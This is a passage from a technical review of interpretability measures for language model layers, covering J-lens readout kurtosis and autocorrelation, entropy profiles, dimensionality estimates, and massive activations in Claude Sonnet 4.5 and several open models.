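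Suppose that a late layer's readout gives the next word at every position, with "feed" at "Keepers", "hungry" at "feed", and so on. Each predicted word has a probability of 0.4 at the position where it is predicted and 0.001 everywhere else. The average is then the same for the next word as for a random one, so the autocorrelation is zero. The two layers may have equally high kurtosis, but only the middle layer's content persists across positions.

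*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), a mathematical analysis of the J-lens, similarly divides the outputs that the lens anticipates into short-horizon token predictions and predictions of key concepts. A next-token prediction is relevant only until that token appears, whereas a key concept may stay relevant for many tokens.

The shuffled baseline is necessary because a readout can also be stable when it doesn't depend on the text. In *a global workspace in language models*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter described early-layer readouts that seemed independent of both the topic and the position in the text. Without the baseline, a meaningless token that ranks first everywhere would count as perfectly persistent. The baseline reduces its score to zero because the token is just as probable at shuffled positions.

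An autocorrelation near zero can therefore mean either that the top token changes at every position or that it never changes. Gurnee and colleagues interpret low autocorrelation as a sign of content that changes from token to token, which makes sense for the last layers but not necessarily for the first. In the extreme case where J_l passes on only one direction, every activation reaches the end of the network as the same vector, apart from its size and sign. The model's final normalization removes the size, so every text produces one of two readouts. The early lens vectors in Sonnet 4.5 occupy only a small part of the dimensions, so its early readouts could be close to this case.

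The autocorrelation also depends on where the shuffled positions come from. Gong and colleagues shuffle positions within the same sequence, so their version measures content that lasts for several tokens but not for the entire sequence. If "zoo" ranks first throughout a sequence, for example, the shuffled baseline cancels the persistence completely. The measure also tracks tokens rather than concepts, so it will tend to fall if the top token changes from "zoo" to "animals", even though the topic is the same.

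### The curves in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In Sonnet 4.5, the kurtosis of the J-lens readouts is near zero through the first third of the layers, then rises, and falls again in the last few layers. Autocorrelation stays close to the shuffled level in the early layers, rises sharply at about the same depth as kurtosis, and remains high across the middle layers. It returns toward the shuffled level at the end, as the lens's top tokens increasingly match the model's next token.

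Gurnee and colleagues take the rise in kurtosis as the start of the middle band. They interpret it to mean that the part of the activations the lens can read carries essentially no meaningful content before this depth. The simultaneous rise in autocorrelation strengthens the case. If the lens favored a few tokens regardless of the text, readouts could be sharply peaked, but autocorrelation would stay near zero because the same tokens would be probable at shuffled positions. Both metrics are high only when the peaks differ between parts of the text but persist from one token to the next.

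The two curves are still not independent evidence, because both come from the same readouts and so from the same matrices J_l. The lens vectors spread over many more dimensions at about the same depth, which would allow readouts to vary with the text in ways they could not in earlier layers. A change in the lens could therefore raise both measures together, even if the kind of information in the residual stream changed only gradually.

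The fall in autocorrelation in the last layers is easy to explain, since the next token is usually different at each position. The fall in kurtosis is more puzzling, because a readout that gives one token a high probability should also be peaked. This may happen because kurtosis depends on how extreme the top logits are relative to the spread of the others. If the last layers spread out the scores of thousands of ordinary tokens, for example by lowering the scores of words that don't fit the grammar, kurtosis could fall even as the top token became more probable.

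### Early kurtosis peaks in open models

Gong and colleagues computed the same measures on ordinary text for five open-weight models, whose kurtosis curves look much less orderly than Sonnet 4.5's. In Llama-3.1-8B, kurtosis spikes in the early layers, before the readouts show sustained persistence. In Gemma-3-12B, it is already high in the initial layers. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3.6-27B each have several local peaks. The researchers also note that kurtosis can rise late in a network as the model shifts toward producing its output, whereas in Sonnet 4.5 it falls late.

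A rule that works for Sonnet 4.5, such as starting the middle band where kurtosis first rises, would give poor results in other models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the kurtosis rule would start the band almost at the input.

Gong and colleagues propose two causes for the early peaks. The first is that the residual stream in the first layers still encodes little besides the current token, so the lens may rank that token or closely related tokens far above the rest. Belrose and colleagues had already found that the logit lens's top token in BLOOM and OPT was often the input token. Such a readout is peaked and has a clear meaning, but it only repeats the input. Autocorrelation helps identify these readouts because their top token usually changes from one position to the next, as the input does.

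The other proposed cause is an uneven arrangement of the unembedding vectors and lens vectors. Tokens with long lens vectors tend to get extreme scores whatever the text is about. Suppose 99% of the lens vectors have the same length, 1% are five times as long, and the activation points in a random direction. The logits are then a mixture of a narrow and a wide Gaussian, with an excess kurtosis of about 11. This is higher than in the earlier example with ten raised tokens, even though the activation contains no information about any token.

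A random baseline could show how much of an early kurtosis spike comes from geometry alone. Gurnee and colleagues compared the kurtosis of their features at 50% relative depth with that of random directions with matching covariance. Researchers could do the same for readouts at every layer. Only kurtosis above the random level would then suggest that the activations point toward particular tokens.

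Because of these problems, Gong and colleagues treat kurtosis only as supporting evidence. They set the boundaries by looking for sustained trends in CKA, autocorrelation, dimensionality and next-token accuracy. Their middle band starts after the early spike in Llama-3.1-8B and continues across the local peaks in the two Qwen models. In Llama-3.3-70B, they place its start around layer 34 of 80, where the geometry of the lens vectors changes and the persistence of the readouts stabilizes.

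This is a sensible way to handle conflicting curves, but it requires judgment because "sustained" has no numerical definition. It also means that a kurtosis peak near the input is not evidence that the middle band starts early, and a dip halfway through is not evidence that it ends there.

### Entropy as an alternative

Entropy also reduces a readout to a single number. If p_w is the probability of token w, the entropy is

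H = -Σ p_w log p_w

Entropy is highest when all tokens are equally probable and zero when one token has all the probability. *Entropy-Lens* (Ali, Caso and colleagues, 2026) computes it for the logit-lens readout at every layer and calls the resulting curve an entropy profile.

They prefer entropy because tokens have no natural order, which they argue makes moments unstable or ill-defined as summaries of a distribution over the vocabulary. Moments are averages of powers, and kurtosis is calculated from two of them. The kurtosis of logits depends only on their values and stays the same if we rearrange the vocabulary, so the point about order does not apply to it. Instability is a more serious concern, since one token in 10,000 can move kurtosis from 0 to 1.

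The earlier example shows how the two measures differ. With 10,000 tokens, entropy can be at most 13.3 bits.

| Logits | Excess kurtosis | Probability of top token | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 0 | About 0.3% | 12.6 bits |
| One raised by 10 | About 1 | 57% | 6.4 bits |
| Ten raised by 10 | About 8 | 9% each | 4.3 bits |
| One raised by 10, then all halved | About 1 | 1.3% | 13.0 bits |

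Halving every logit leaves kurtosis unchanged, because the formula divides by the spread of the logits. But halving them can cut the top token's probability from 57% to 1.3% and raise entropy almost to its maximum. Kurtosis measures how far a few tokens stand out from the others but not how much probability they receive, which entropy measures.

Ali and colleagues interpret changes in entropy as changes in the number of candidates for the next token. To test this, they counted how many of the most probable tokens are needed at each layer to reach 60% of the total probability. Across four models, layer-to-layer changes in this count had rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.88 with changes in entropy.

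They then compared 12 models from the GPT, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 100 million to 9 billion parameters. The entropy profiles clustered by family, not size, and within a family they lined up well when plotted against relative depth. In GPT models, entropy started high and gradually fell. In Llama models, it started low, rose and stayed high for a long stretch, then fell again at the end.

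The low initial entropy in Llama models is consistent with the early kurtosis spike in Llama-3.1-8B. Because the entropy was measured with the logit lens, this agreement suggests that peaked early readouts in this family are not specific to the J-lens.

Results for the middle layers are harder to reconcile. In these layers, logit-lens readouts of Llama models have their highest entropy, whereas J-lens readouts of Sonnet 4.5 have high kurtosis. These results are compatible because the models and lenses differ, and because a readout can have both high kurtosis and high entropy. But a claim that middle-layer readouts are "peaked" has to specify the lens and the measure. High entropy could also mean that the logit lens decodes these layers poorly, rather than that the model has many candidates for the next token. Interpreting entropy in terms of candidates assumes that intermediate readouts are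 guesses about the next token, which the three-band picture disputes for the middle layers.

### Does the J-lens favor persistent content?

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the J-lens's averaging over positions and texts favors some directions in the residual stream over others. For a direction v of length 1, the strength of the lens's response is a product of three factors:

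||J_l v|| = a(v) × ρ_lag(v) × ρ_context(v)

The factor a(v) is the average size of the effect that a small change along v has on the final residual stream. Lag coherence, ρ_lag, measures how well the effects at different later positions agree, on a scale from 0 to 1. Context coherence, ρ_context, measures agreement across texts in the same way.

For instance, if a change has an effect of +1 at each of four later positions, the average is 1. If the effects are +1, -1, +1 and -1, the average is 0, although the effect is just as large at every position. Ostrow and colleagues give a document's overall topic as an example of content with a steady effect, and the type of word as an example of content whose effect changes quickly.

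The researchers tested the theory on small artificial tasks. In one, three hidden states moved around rings of eight positions. One state tended to stay where it was, another tended to advance by two positions per step, and the third by four, which took it to the opposite side of the ring. They trained two-layer transformers to predict the resulting sequences and applied the J-lens to them. The theory predicts that the lens will respond most strongly to the state that stays put and least to the one that jumps across the ring. This order appeared in every training run at one layer and in all but one run at the other.

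The theory implies that some of the high autocorrelation in the middle layers may come from the lens itself. If the J-lens responds more strongly to topics than to rapidly changing content, topics will rank first more often than their share of the activation would suggest. The evidence for the size of this effect is weak because Ostrow and colleagues studied only toy models. A language model's middle layers may well be rich in persistent content, which would also produce high autocorrelation.

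The J-lens's bias toward persistent content does not alone explain why autocorrelation rises a third of the way through Sonnet 4.5, since the J-lens averages over later positions at every layer. But the bias could contribute to the fall at the end. Information moves between positions only through attention, so a change at one position can affect later positions less when fewer layers remain. Near the end of the network, J_l mostly reflects effects at the same position, and the bias should largely disappear.

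Autocorrelation curves from other lenses would help separate the two explanations. The logit lens doesn't average over positions, so a similar curve from it would be evidence that the persistence belongs to the activations. Ostrow and colleagues also propose a family of J-lenses that weight later positions by a wave of adjustable frequency instead of equally. In their toy models, tuning the frequency revealed the faster-moving states. In a language model, such a lens might show whether the middle layers also hold a lot of rapidly changing content that the standard J-lens suppresses.

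### Changing the lens recipe and the fitting text

Gurnee and colleagues tested several other ways to build the J-lens for Sonnet 4.5. They varied whether the lens maps to the last or the penultimate layer, and whether it counts effects at the same position, at later positions or at both. In one variant they held the attention patterns fixed, so a change in the activation could alter what information attention moves but not where it comes from. They also tried taking the median of the matrices from different prompts instead of the mean.

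The variants performed similarly. Mapping to the penultimate layer and taking the mean was slightly better at recovering hidden steps such as "Mars", and holding attention fixed sometimes gave lens vectors with a larger causal effect on the output. Using more than ten prompts improved results only modestly, and about 100 prompts are usable according to the code's README. Restricting the kind of text did not meaningfully improve results, nor did leaving out the first tokens of each sequence or the positions before non-alphanumeric tokens such as punctuation.

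These results make it unlikely that the hidden concepts in the middle layers depend on one particular recipe. But the tests measured the recovery of concepts and the effects of removing them, not kurtosis or autocorrelation at each layer, so the boundaries might still move under another recipe. Testing the variant that counts only effects at the same position would be especially informative, because that variant removes the averaging that may favor persistent content.

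The language of the fitting text can make a much larger difference to individual readouts. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted J-lenses on English and on Chinese web text and applied them to the same activations. On a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, at layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, the English lens ranked "London" first, while the Chinese lens ranked "伦敦" (London) first.

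In Ministral-3-8B, the English and Chinese lenses disagreed about the top token on 64% to 100% of 80 prompts, depending on the layer. Two lenses fitted on different samples of the same language disagreed on only 1% to 10%, so ordinary sampling variation cannot explain the gap. In Qwen3.5-9B, the English and Chinese lenses disagreed on 51% to 80% of prompts, and tripling the fitting text to 300 passages made little difference. Even when fitted on the same English text, the J-lens and a regression-based lens related to the tuned lens disagreed on 49% to 92% of prompts.

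Lenses with different top tokens sometimes still agreed on content. To measure this, He and colleagues broke the unembedding vectors down into features that words with related meanings could share. At layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, the English and Chinese lenses had different top tokens on 51% of prompts, but the same feature contributed most to both lenses' top scores on 75%. At the earliest layer tested, the top feature matched on only 26%. In Ministral-3-8B, it matched on 44% to 45% at the earliest layer tested, even though the top tokens there differed on every prompt.

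The fitting text therefore matters most for claims about what a band contains, especially about the language in which a model works. Gurnee and colleagues found English words in the middle layers on a Chinese prompt and took them as a sign that the intermediate computation was in English. A lens fitted on Chinese text might have shown Chinese words instead. On 39 of the 80 prompts, the most frequent script across the tested layers of Qwen3.5-9B was Latin for the English lens and Chinese for the Chinese lens. If a lens shows the word "London", it is safer to conclude that the layer encodes something about London than that it encodes the English word.

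This problem affects the boundaries of the bands less. Kurtosis depends on how far the top tokens stand out, not on which tokens they are, so replacing "London" with its Chinese equivalent could leave it unchanged. Autocorrelation could also stay the same if the replacement is consistent from one position to the next. But if a lens alternates between the two words, the top token will change while the concept stays the same. He and colleagues read only the final position of each prompt, at four layers per model, so their results do not show how often this happens. Until someone measures the curves with lenses fitted on different languages, comparisons between models are most reliable when all the lenses are fitted on the same text.

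## How many dimensions does each layer use?

The early lens vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 occupy only a small part of the residual stream, and this alone can raise CKA scores and make readouts of different texts look alike. Researchers have several ways to count the dimensions that a set of vectors uses, and the results can differ by a factor of 200 on the same vectors.

The number of dimensions depends even more on which vectors are measured. In the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, the lens vectors spread over most of the residual stream, whereas in the middle layers of several open models, the activations collapse almost onto a single direction. Both can happen in the same layer, because lens vectors and activations are different objects and one token with an enormous activation causes most of the collapse.

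### Three linear measures

The usual starting point is the covariance matrix of the vectors. Its eigenvalues, λ_1, λ_2 and so on in descending order, are the variances along the principal components. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives the shares p_1, p_2 and so on, which add up to 1. Three measures turn these numbers into a single dimensionality:

- The component count is the smallest number of components whose shares add up to a chosen total, such as 90%.
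- The participation ratio is (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i².
- The exponential of the entropy is exp(-Σ p_i ln p_i). Many papers call it the effective rank.

Suppose the eigenvalues are 8, 1 and 1. The first component holds 80% of the variance and the first two hold 90%, so it takes two components to reach 90%. The participation ratio is 10² / (8² + 1² + 1²), or about 1.5. The shares of the variance are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Their entropy is 0.64, and exp(0.64) is about 1.9.

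These values are close, but a long tail of small eigenvalues makes them diverge. The second column below has one eigenvalue of 100 and a thousand of 0.1, so half of the variance lies along one direction.

| Measure | 8, 1, 1 | 100, then 0.1 a thousand times |
|---|---|---|
| Component count at 90% | 2 | 801 |
| Participation ratio | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Exponential of the entropy | 1.9 | 63 |

The participation ratio squares the eigenvalues, so it depends mostly on the largest ones. If one component has a share p of the variance, the ratio is at most 1/p², however the remaining variance is distributed. The number of components needed to reach 90% of the variance depends mostly on the tail, because the count includes small components until the total reaches that threshold.

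The term "effective rank" can also be ambiguous. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) computes the entropy from singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues if the data are centered. This gives more weight to directions with low variance. For eigenvalues of 8, 1 and 1, using singular values raises the effective rank from 1.9 to 2.6.

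### The lens vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues measured each layer's component count, which is the fraction of the residual stream's dimensions needed to capture a given share of the variance across the lens vectors W_U J_l.

In the early layers, the lens vectors span a small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions. This fraction rises sharply at a relative depth of about 38%, where kurtosis and autocorrelation also rise, and the vectors then span most of the residual stream. Within the middle band, dimensionality is lowest in the first half. It rises again, less steeply, at the start of the late band.

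This last rise follows from the construction of the lens. Because later layers only add to the residual stream, the Jacobian for the same position is

∂h_final,t / ∂h_l,t = I + ∂(later updates)_t / ∂h_l,t

where I is the identity matrix. Toward the end of the network, few updates remain and the second term shrinks, as do the effects on later positions. The average J_l therefore approaches a multiple of the identity, and the lens vectors approach the same multiple of the rows of W_U.

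Multiplying all vectors by the same number changes none of the three measures, so the curve has to end at the dimensionality of the unembedding matrix, whatever the last layers do. The late rise shows that the lens vectors were less spread out in earlier layers, but it is not evidence that the late layers have a special function.

Low values near the input are also partly what we would expect from a deep network. Suppose every layer strengthens changes along one direction by 10% and leaves changes along another the same size. If two changes start out equal, the one along the first direction is about 7 times as large as the other after 20 layers, and about 300 times as large after 60. The more layers lie ahead, the more a few directions can dominate J_l. Averaging over texts can reduce the number of dominant directions further, because effects that vary from text to text cancel.

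However, compounding at a constant rate would produce a gradual slope, so the sharp rise at 38% depth is the most informative part of the curve. It shows that from that depth on, later layers respond, on average, to a much wider range of directions.

### Intrinsic dimension

All three linear measures count straight directions. A coiled thread occupies three of them, but its intrinsic dimension is 1 because a single number, the distance along the thread, is enough to locate any point on it.

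The TwoNN estimator obtains the intrinsic dimension from the distances between data points. For each point, it finds the distance r_1 to the nearest neighbor and the distance r_2 to the second nearest. In d dimensions, the volume of a ball grows with the d-th power of its radius. If the points are evenly dense in this small region, the nearest neighbor is equally likely to lie anywhere in the ball of radius r_2. The probability that it lies within the smaller radius r_2/μ is then μ^(-d), which is also the probability that the ratio r_2/r_1 exceeds μ. It follows that the natural logarithm of the ratio averages 1/d, so for N points

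d ≈ N / Σ ln(r_2 / r_1)

In high dimensions, a point's two nearest neighbors are almost equally far away, so the ratio of their distances is close to 1. A typical ratio of 1.65 gives a dimension of 2, and a typical ratio of 1.05 gives about 20.

Noise can distort the smallest distances, so a related estimator, GRIDE, compares more distant neighbors, such as the 32nd and the 64th. It also lets researchers look for a range of distances over which the estimate is stable.

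Linear and intrinsic dimension can vary independently. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) reports that the paths activations follow during reasoning have an intrinsic dimension of about 20 to 25, regardless of subject or model size, while their global dimensionality varies widely.

### Peaks in the activations of trained models

*The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) uses TwoNN to estimate the intrinsic dimension of activations at each layer of transformers trained on proteins or images. It averages the token vectors in each sequence, so each protein or image becomes a single point.

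In the ESM-2 protein models, the dimension peaked within roughly the first third of the layers. The peak was about 20, 25 and 32 in the models with 35 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters, respectively. The dimension then fell to between 5 and 7, stayed there for more than half of the layers, and rose toward its input value at the end. These models learn to fill in missing parts of a sequence, which may explain why their last layers resemble the first. The iGPT image models also had an early peak, between 25 and 32, followed by a minimum of 22 at 30% to 40% of the way through the layers. The two larger iGPT models had a second, shallower peak.

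Valeriani and colleagues also found that about half of a protein's nearest neighbors changed from one layer to the next in the first 40% of the ESM-2 layers. In the plateau layers of the larger models, fewer than 10% changed. Image categories and distant evolutionary relationships between proteins were easiest to recover after the peak, where the dimension was low.

The dimension also peaks in language models, but abstract information seems to appear during the peak rather than after it. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, studied OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B, which all have 32 layers and 4,096-dimensional activations. They took 20-token sequences from novels, Wikipedia and a mixed collection of texts, and used GRIDE to estimate the dimension from only the last token's activation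 in each sequence.

The estimated dimensions were in the tens. In four of the models, the main peak in dimension began around layer 6 or 7 and had mostly ended by layer 20, so it covered roughly 20% to 60% of the model's depth. In OPT, it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. A second peak near the final layer was usually smaller. Shuffling the words of each text kept the dimension low in every layer, and untrained models had no peak, so the peaks depend on both training and meaningful text.

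Cheng and colleagues then trained small classifiers on the activations at each layer. Classifiers for surface properties, such as sentence length, became less accurate as the dimension rose. Classifiers that detected swapped words, clauses in the wrong order or a word that made no sense in context generally reached their best accuracy during the peak and stayed near it afterward. Simple classifiers for sentiment and toxic language also leveled off during the peak. This is good evidence that abstract information becomes easier to extract during the peak, although it does not show that the high dimension makes this possible.

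The peak layers of different models also resembled one another, in that texts that were close in one model tended to be close in another. The researchers measured this by taking each text's nearest neighbor in one model and checking how highly it ranked among that text's neighbors in the other. The activations of OPT and Pythia, which had the highest dimensions, predicted neighbors in the other models better than those models' activations predicted neighbors in OPT and Pythia. Some layers outside the peaks were also highly similar across models.

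Models whose peak started earlier tended to predict text better. The rank correlation between the start of the peak and the average prediction error was 0.65. But this correlation is based on only 15 points, from five models and three collections of text, and the points are not independent.

Valeriani and colleagues associated abstract information with the valley after the peak, whereas Cheng and colleagues found it at the peak itself. Cheng and colleagues suggest that different methods may explain part of the disagreement. An average over all tokens differs from the last token's activation, and a nearest-neighbor classifier can miss information that a trained one finds.

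In *The Geometry of Tokens in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) used the tokens within a single text as the points instead of comparing texts. They analyzed 2,244 texts of 1,024 tokens each in Llama 3 8B and also found a peak in dimension in the early to middle layers. They checked this pattern on examples in Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. Shuffling the tokens made the peak higher, which shows how much the choice of points can matter.

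The two results are compatible. The dimension within one text is higher when each token's two nearest neighbors are at more similar distances from it, which is plausible when the tokens are mostly unrelated. Across texts, a higher dimension means that whole texts differ in more ways, and a model may represent fewer such differences when none of the texts makes sense.

### Do these estimates measure dimension?

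Schulte and Rügamer (2026) argue in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that the estimates do not track the true intrinsic dimension. Almost all neural network layers are Lipschitz maps, which stretch distances by no more than a fixed factor and so cannot increase the dimension of a set. The true dimension can therefore only stay the same or fall from layer to layer.

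Schulte and Rügamer confirmed that the estimates nevertheless rise in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, using the last token of each of 10,000 Wikipedia passages. On artificial data, they also showed that the estimators underestimate the dimension by more as the true dimension increases. Because the estimates rise across layers where the true dimension cannot, their error must vary between layers, so the curve's shape is wrong as well as its height.

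A language model has only finitely many possible input texts of a given length, so its activations on them form a finite set, which has dimension zero in the strict mathematical sense. The curves must therefore depend on the spacing between a limited number of samples.

A layer could raise such an estimate by folding or stretching the data, which changes the distances between points without adding any new way for them to vary. For example, a long thread packed tightly into a box is still one-dimensional up close. But if we know only a few thousand scattered points on it, their nearest neighbors usually lie on other strands, so the points appear to fill three dimensions.

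This objection changes the interpretation of the peaks, but Schulte and Rügamer do not dispute the measurements. Cheng and colleagues' classifier results and the similarity between models also don't depend on what the GRIDE value means. It is safer to say that neighboring texts become more nearly equidistant in these layers than to say that the model creates new dimensions.

### Compression valleys and massive activations

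Linear measures often show the opposite pattern in the middle layers. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues put the activations of all tokens in a prompt into one matrix and computed the entropy of its squared singular values (*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, 2025). In Pythia, Llama 3, Qwen2, Gemma and BLOOM models, this entropy dropped to very low values in the middle layers and rose again toward the final layers, a pattern the researchers call a compression valley.

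The cause is massive activations, which *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) defines as extreme values that a handful of tokens have in a few coordinates. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), these values are hundreds or thousands of times the typical size, occur at a single token position, and barely change from one input to another. That position usually holds the start marker, a special token that many models place before the text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that massive activations appear abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction.

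Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that a single such token is enough to cause the collapse. Let M be the squared length of the start marker's activation, R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and c = M/R. The largest direction's share of the sum of squares is then at least

(c + α) / (c + 1)

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other activations align with the start marker's. Even if α is zero, the share approaches 1 as c grows.

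A text might have 1,000 tokens with perpendicular activations, where the start marker's activation has length 1,000 and each of the others has length 1. M is then 1,000,000 and R is 999, so one direction holds at least 99.9% of the total. The exponential of the entropy is 1.01. Removing the start marker raises this to 999. The other tokens use 999 dimensions in both cases, but the measure does not reflect them when the start marker is included.

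In six models running on 7,500 math problems, the start marker's activation grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 at the layer where entropy dropped. Layer-to-layer changes in this activation and in entropy had an average correlation of -0.9. In Gemma 7B, the start marker's activation was already large at the input, and the same imbalance between it and the other tokens developed as their activations shrank.

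Experiments also tested the cause directly. In Llama 3 8B, removing what the first layer's MLP adds to the start marker kept the marker's activation within twice the length of the others, and entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, massive activations develop in several stages, and only blocking every stage removed the valley completely.

The size of the recovery is hard to judge because the text gives these values in bits, but the label on the comparison of models describes the entropy as normalized. Half a bit would correspond to only about 1.4 directions, so the activations would remain highly concentrated even without the outlier. This is possible because the calculation does not subtract the average activation, so any direction that all tokens share also counts. If 0.5 is instead a normalized value, the activations would be spread much more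 widely.

From these results, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose three phases. Early layers, up to about 20% of the depth, mix information between tokens. Middle layers, up to about 85%, compress that information, and late layers refine the prediction. These phases resemble the three bands in Sonnet 4.5, but their boundaries depend on when one token's activation grows and when the others reach a similar size. In Llama 3 8B, that growth occurs in the first layer, so the "middle" phase starts almost at the input.

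They also suggest that the few dominant directions preserve high-level context and discard redundant detail. As evidence, they cite their finding that simple classifiers usually work best on activations from 25% to 75% of the depth. But the dominant direction is nearly the same for every text, so it cannot contain much information about any particular text. The useful information must lie mostly in the remaining directions, which hardly affect the entropy. A direct test would be to remove the massive activation and see whether the classifiers get worse.

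Massive activations also seem to be avoidable. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* describes a model with 1.4 billion parameters that Park and colleagues trained on a trillion tokens. They avoided the usual outliers by replacing the standard Adam optimizer. In experiments from *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, changes to normalization suppressed massive activations, but attention still concentrated on tokens like the start marker, a pattern called an attention sink. A compression valley may therefore reflect a model's design and training more than a stage that all language models need.

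### How lens vectors can spread out while activations collapse

The valley and the high-dimensional peak occur in some of the same models, including Llama-3-8B and Pythia-6.9B. The two methods give different results because Cheng and colleagues used only the last token of each text, which leaves out the start marker, and because their estimator is less sensitive to a single outlier. In TwoNN, for example, a distant point contributes only one ratio out of thousands, but in a covariance matrix it can outweigh all the other points.

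A more basic difference is that lens vectors reflect how later layers respond to a direction, not how much activations vary along it. Activations can vary greatly along a direction that has little influence on the output, and vice versa.

A residual stream with three dimensions is enough to show the two moving in opposite directions between an early and a middle layer.

| | Early layer | Middle layer |
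|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues of activations | 8, 1, 1 | 98, 1, 1 |
| Participation ratio of activations | 1.5 | 1.04 |
| Eigenvalues of lens vectors | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Participation ratio of lens vectors | 1 | 3 |

By the middle layer, one activation direction has grown until it dominates the variance. The variance along the other two is unchanged, but the later layers now respond to them as well. The activations therefore appear compressed while the lens vectors appear expanded, and measuring only one of them would miss the other change.

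Removing outliers can bring the activations closer to the second picture. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) measured the effective rank of 10 million activations from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, excluding any whose length was more than five standard deviations from the mean. The effective rank was about 90% of the 4,096 dimensions for the residual stream and about 60% for the output of attention alone. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found an almost complete collapse in the middle layers of the closely related Llama 3 8B when they included the start marker.

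Outliers can also be particular coordinates that vary strongly across many tokens. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the most variable coordinate held about 9% of the variance on average, ranging from 1% to 17% depending on the model. The top five held about 19%. A 9% share limits the participation ratio to about 120, and a 17% share limits it to about 35, even in a model with thousands of dimensions. To check for this effect, the paper recomputed its measures after clipping the values of the five most variable coordinates to within three standard deviations of their means.

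Nearest-neighbor estimates can have the opposite problem and come out too high when some vectors are unusually short. *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (2026) examined 11 embedding matrices. In eight, removing the shortest 10% of the vectors lowered the TwoNN estimate by 22% to 86%. Removing a random 10% slightly raised the estimate from a closely related method.

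Short vectors all lie near the origin, so they are almost equally distant from any point far away. If a token's two nearest neighbors are both short vectors, the ratio of their distances, r_2/r_1, is close to 1 and the dimension appears high. Any estimate of the intrinsic dimension of lens vectors would need to be checked for this effect.

### Reading a dimensionality curve

The meaning of a curve of dimensionality against depth depends on which vectors it was computed from. *CAST* (Fu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) fits a linear map from each layer's activations to those of the next, and computes effective rank by counting the map's singular values that exceed a fraction of the largest one. This rank drops in the middle layers of GPT-2, Llama-3.2-1B and a small DeepSeek-R1 model, then recovers. The drop need not be a compression valley, because the rank describes the map between layers rather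 than the activations or lens vectors. It can be low because a layer amplifies one direction strongly, even if the activations remain spread out.

The estimator and the amount of data can matter just as much. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) collected activations for 200 prompts and found only 50 to 140 important dimensions at three different depths in a Qwen and a Llama model. The Llama model has 4,096 dimensions, 90% of which would be about 3,700. If each prompt contributed one vector, 200 prompts could not have revealed more than 200 dimensions, so the low count does not establish that the other dimensions are unused. The method also counts singular values above a fixed threshold of 0.01, so multiplying all activations by 10 could change the count.

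Finally, a curve can change completely with the choice of tokens. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found very large activations in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B and GPT-2 models, where one or two components were enough to explain 50% to 90% of the variance. Llama-3-8B needed hundreds of components at every depth, and its largest activation values were only about 30 to 40. Yet Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found massive activations and a deep valley in Llama-3-8B. The results probably differ because *Model Internal Sleuthing* studies how models represent individual words, while Llama's massive activation is on the start marker. Recomputing a curve without the first token is an easy way to check whether it describes the text or only that marker.

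## Are the early layers empty of abstract content, or can the lens not read them?

J-lens readouts are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers. Gurnee and colleagues leave two explanations open. The early layers may hold no content that the model could put into words, perhaps because such content takes several layers to form. Or they may hold it in a form that the J-lens misses, because the lens replaces the many layers between an early layer and the final one with a single average map.

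Two tests could distinguish these explanations. One is to search the layers before a relative depth of 38% with a better lens or another method, which should find concepts only if the current lens is missing them. The other is to remove a concept's direction from those layers, which should damage the model's answers only if the concept is present there.

For at least some concepts, the evidence suggests that early layers contain abstract content the lens cannot read, mostly at the words that evoke those concepts. But the lens's limits don't fully explain why abstract content becomes readable only in later layers, because an experiment that uses no lens also shows a change near 38% depth.

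Early layers certainly hold information about the current token, and they may hold a lot about grammar. They are "empty" in the sense used here if they don't also hold concepts such as "Mars" in a form that a linear readout can find and later layers use.

### Three lenses with different failures

Gurnee and colleagues compared the logit lens, the tuned lens and the J-lens at each layer. For each pair of lenses, they measured the average cosine similarity between the vectors the two lenses assign to the same token, the difference between the two lenses' readout distributions, and how often both lenses rank the same token first. Up to 33% depth, the lenses in every pair almost never ranked the same token first, and their readout distributions were far apart.

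We would expect the three lenses to disagree if the early layers were empty, since each would produce its own kind of noise. They could also disagree if the layers had content but the lenses were faulty. The lens vectors are more informative because they show that the lenses fail for different reasons.

In the early layers, the logit lens and the tuned lens assign almost the same vectors to tokens, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, but their readouts differ greatly. The matrix A_l barely changes the vectors in these layers, so the difference comes from the constant b_l, which the vector comparison leaves out. When Gurnee and colleagues removed b_l, the two lenses gave nearly identical readouts. The tuned lens therefore predicts better in the early layers only because it adds the same vector for every text.

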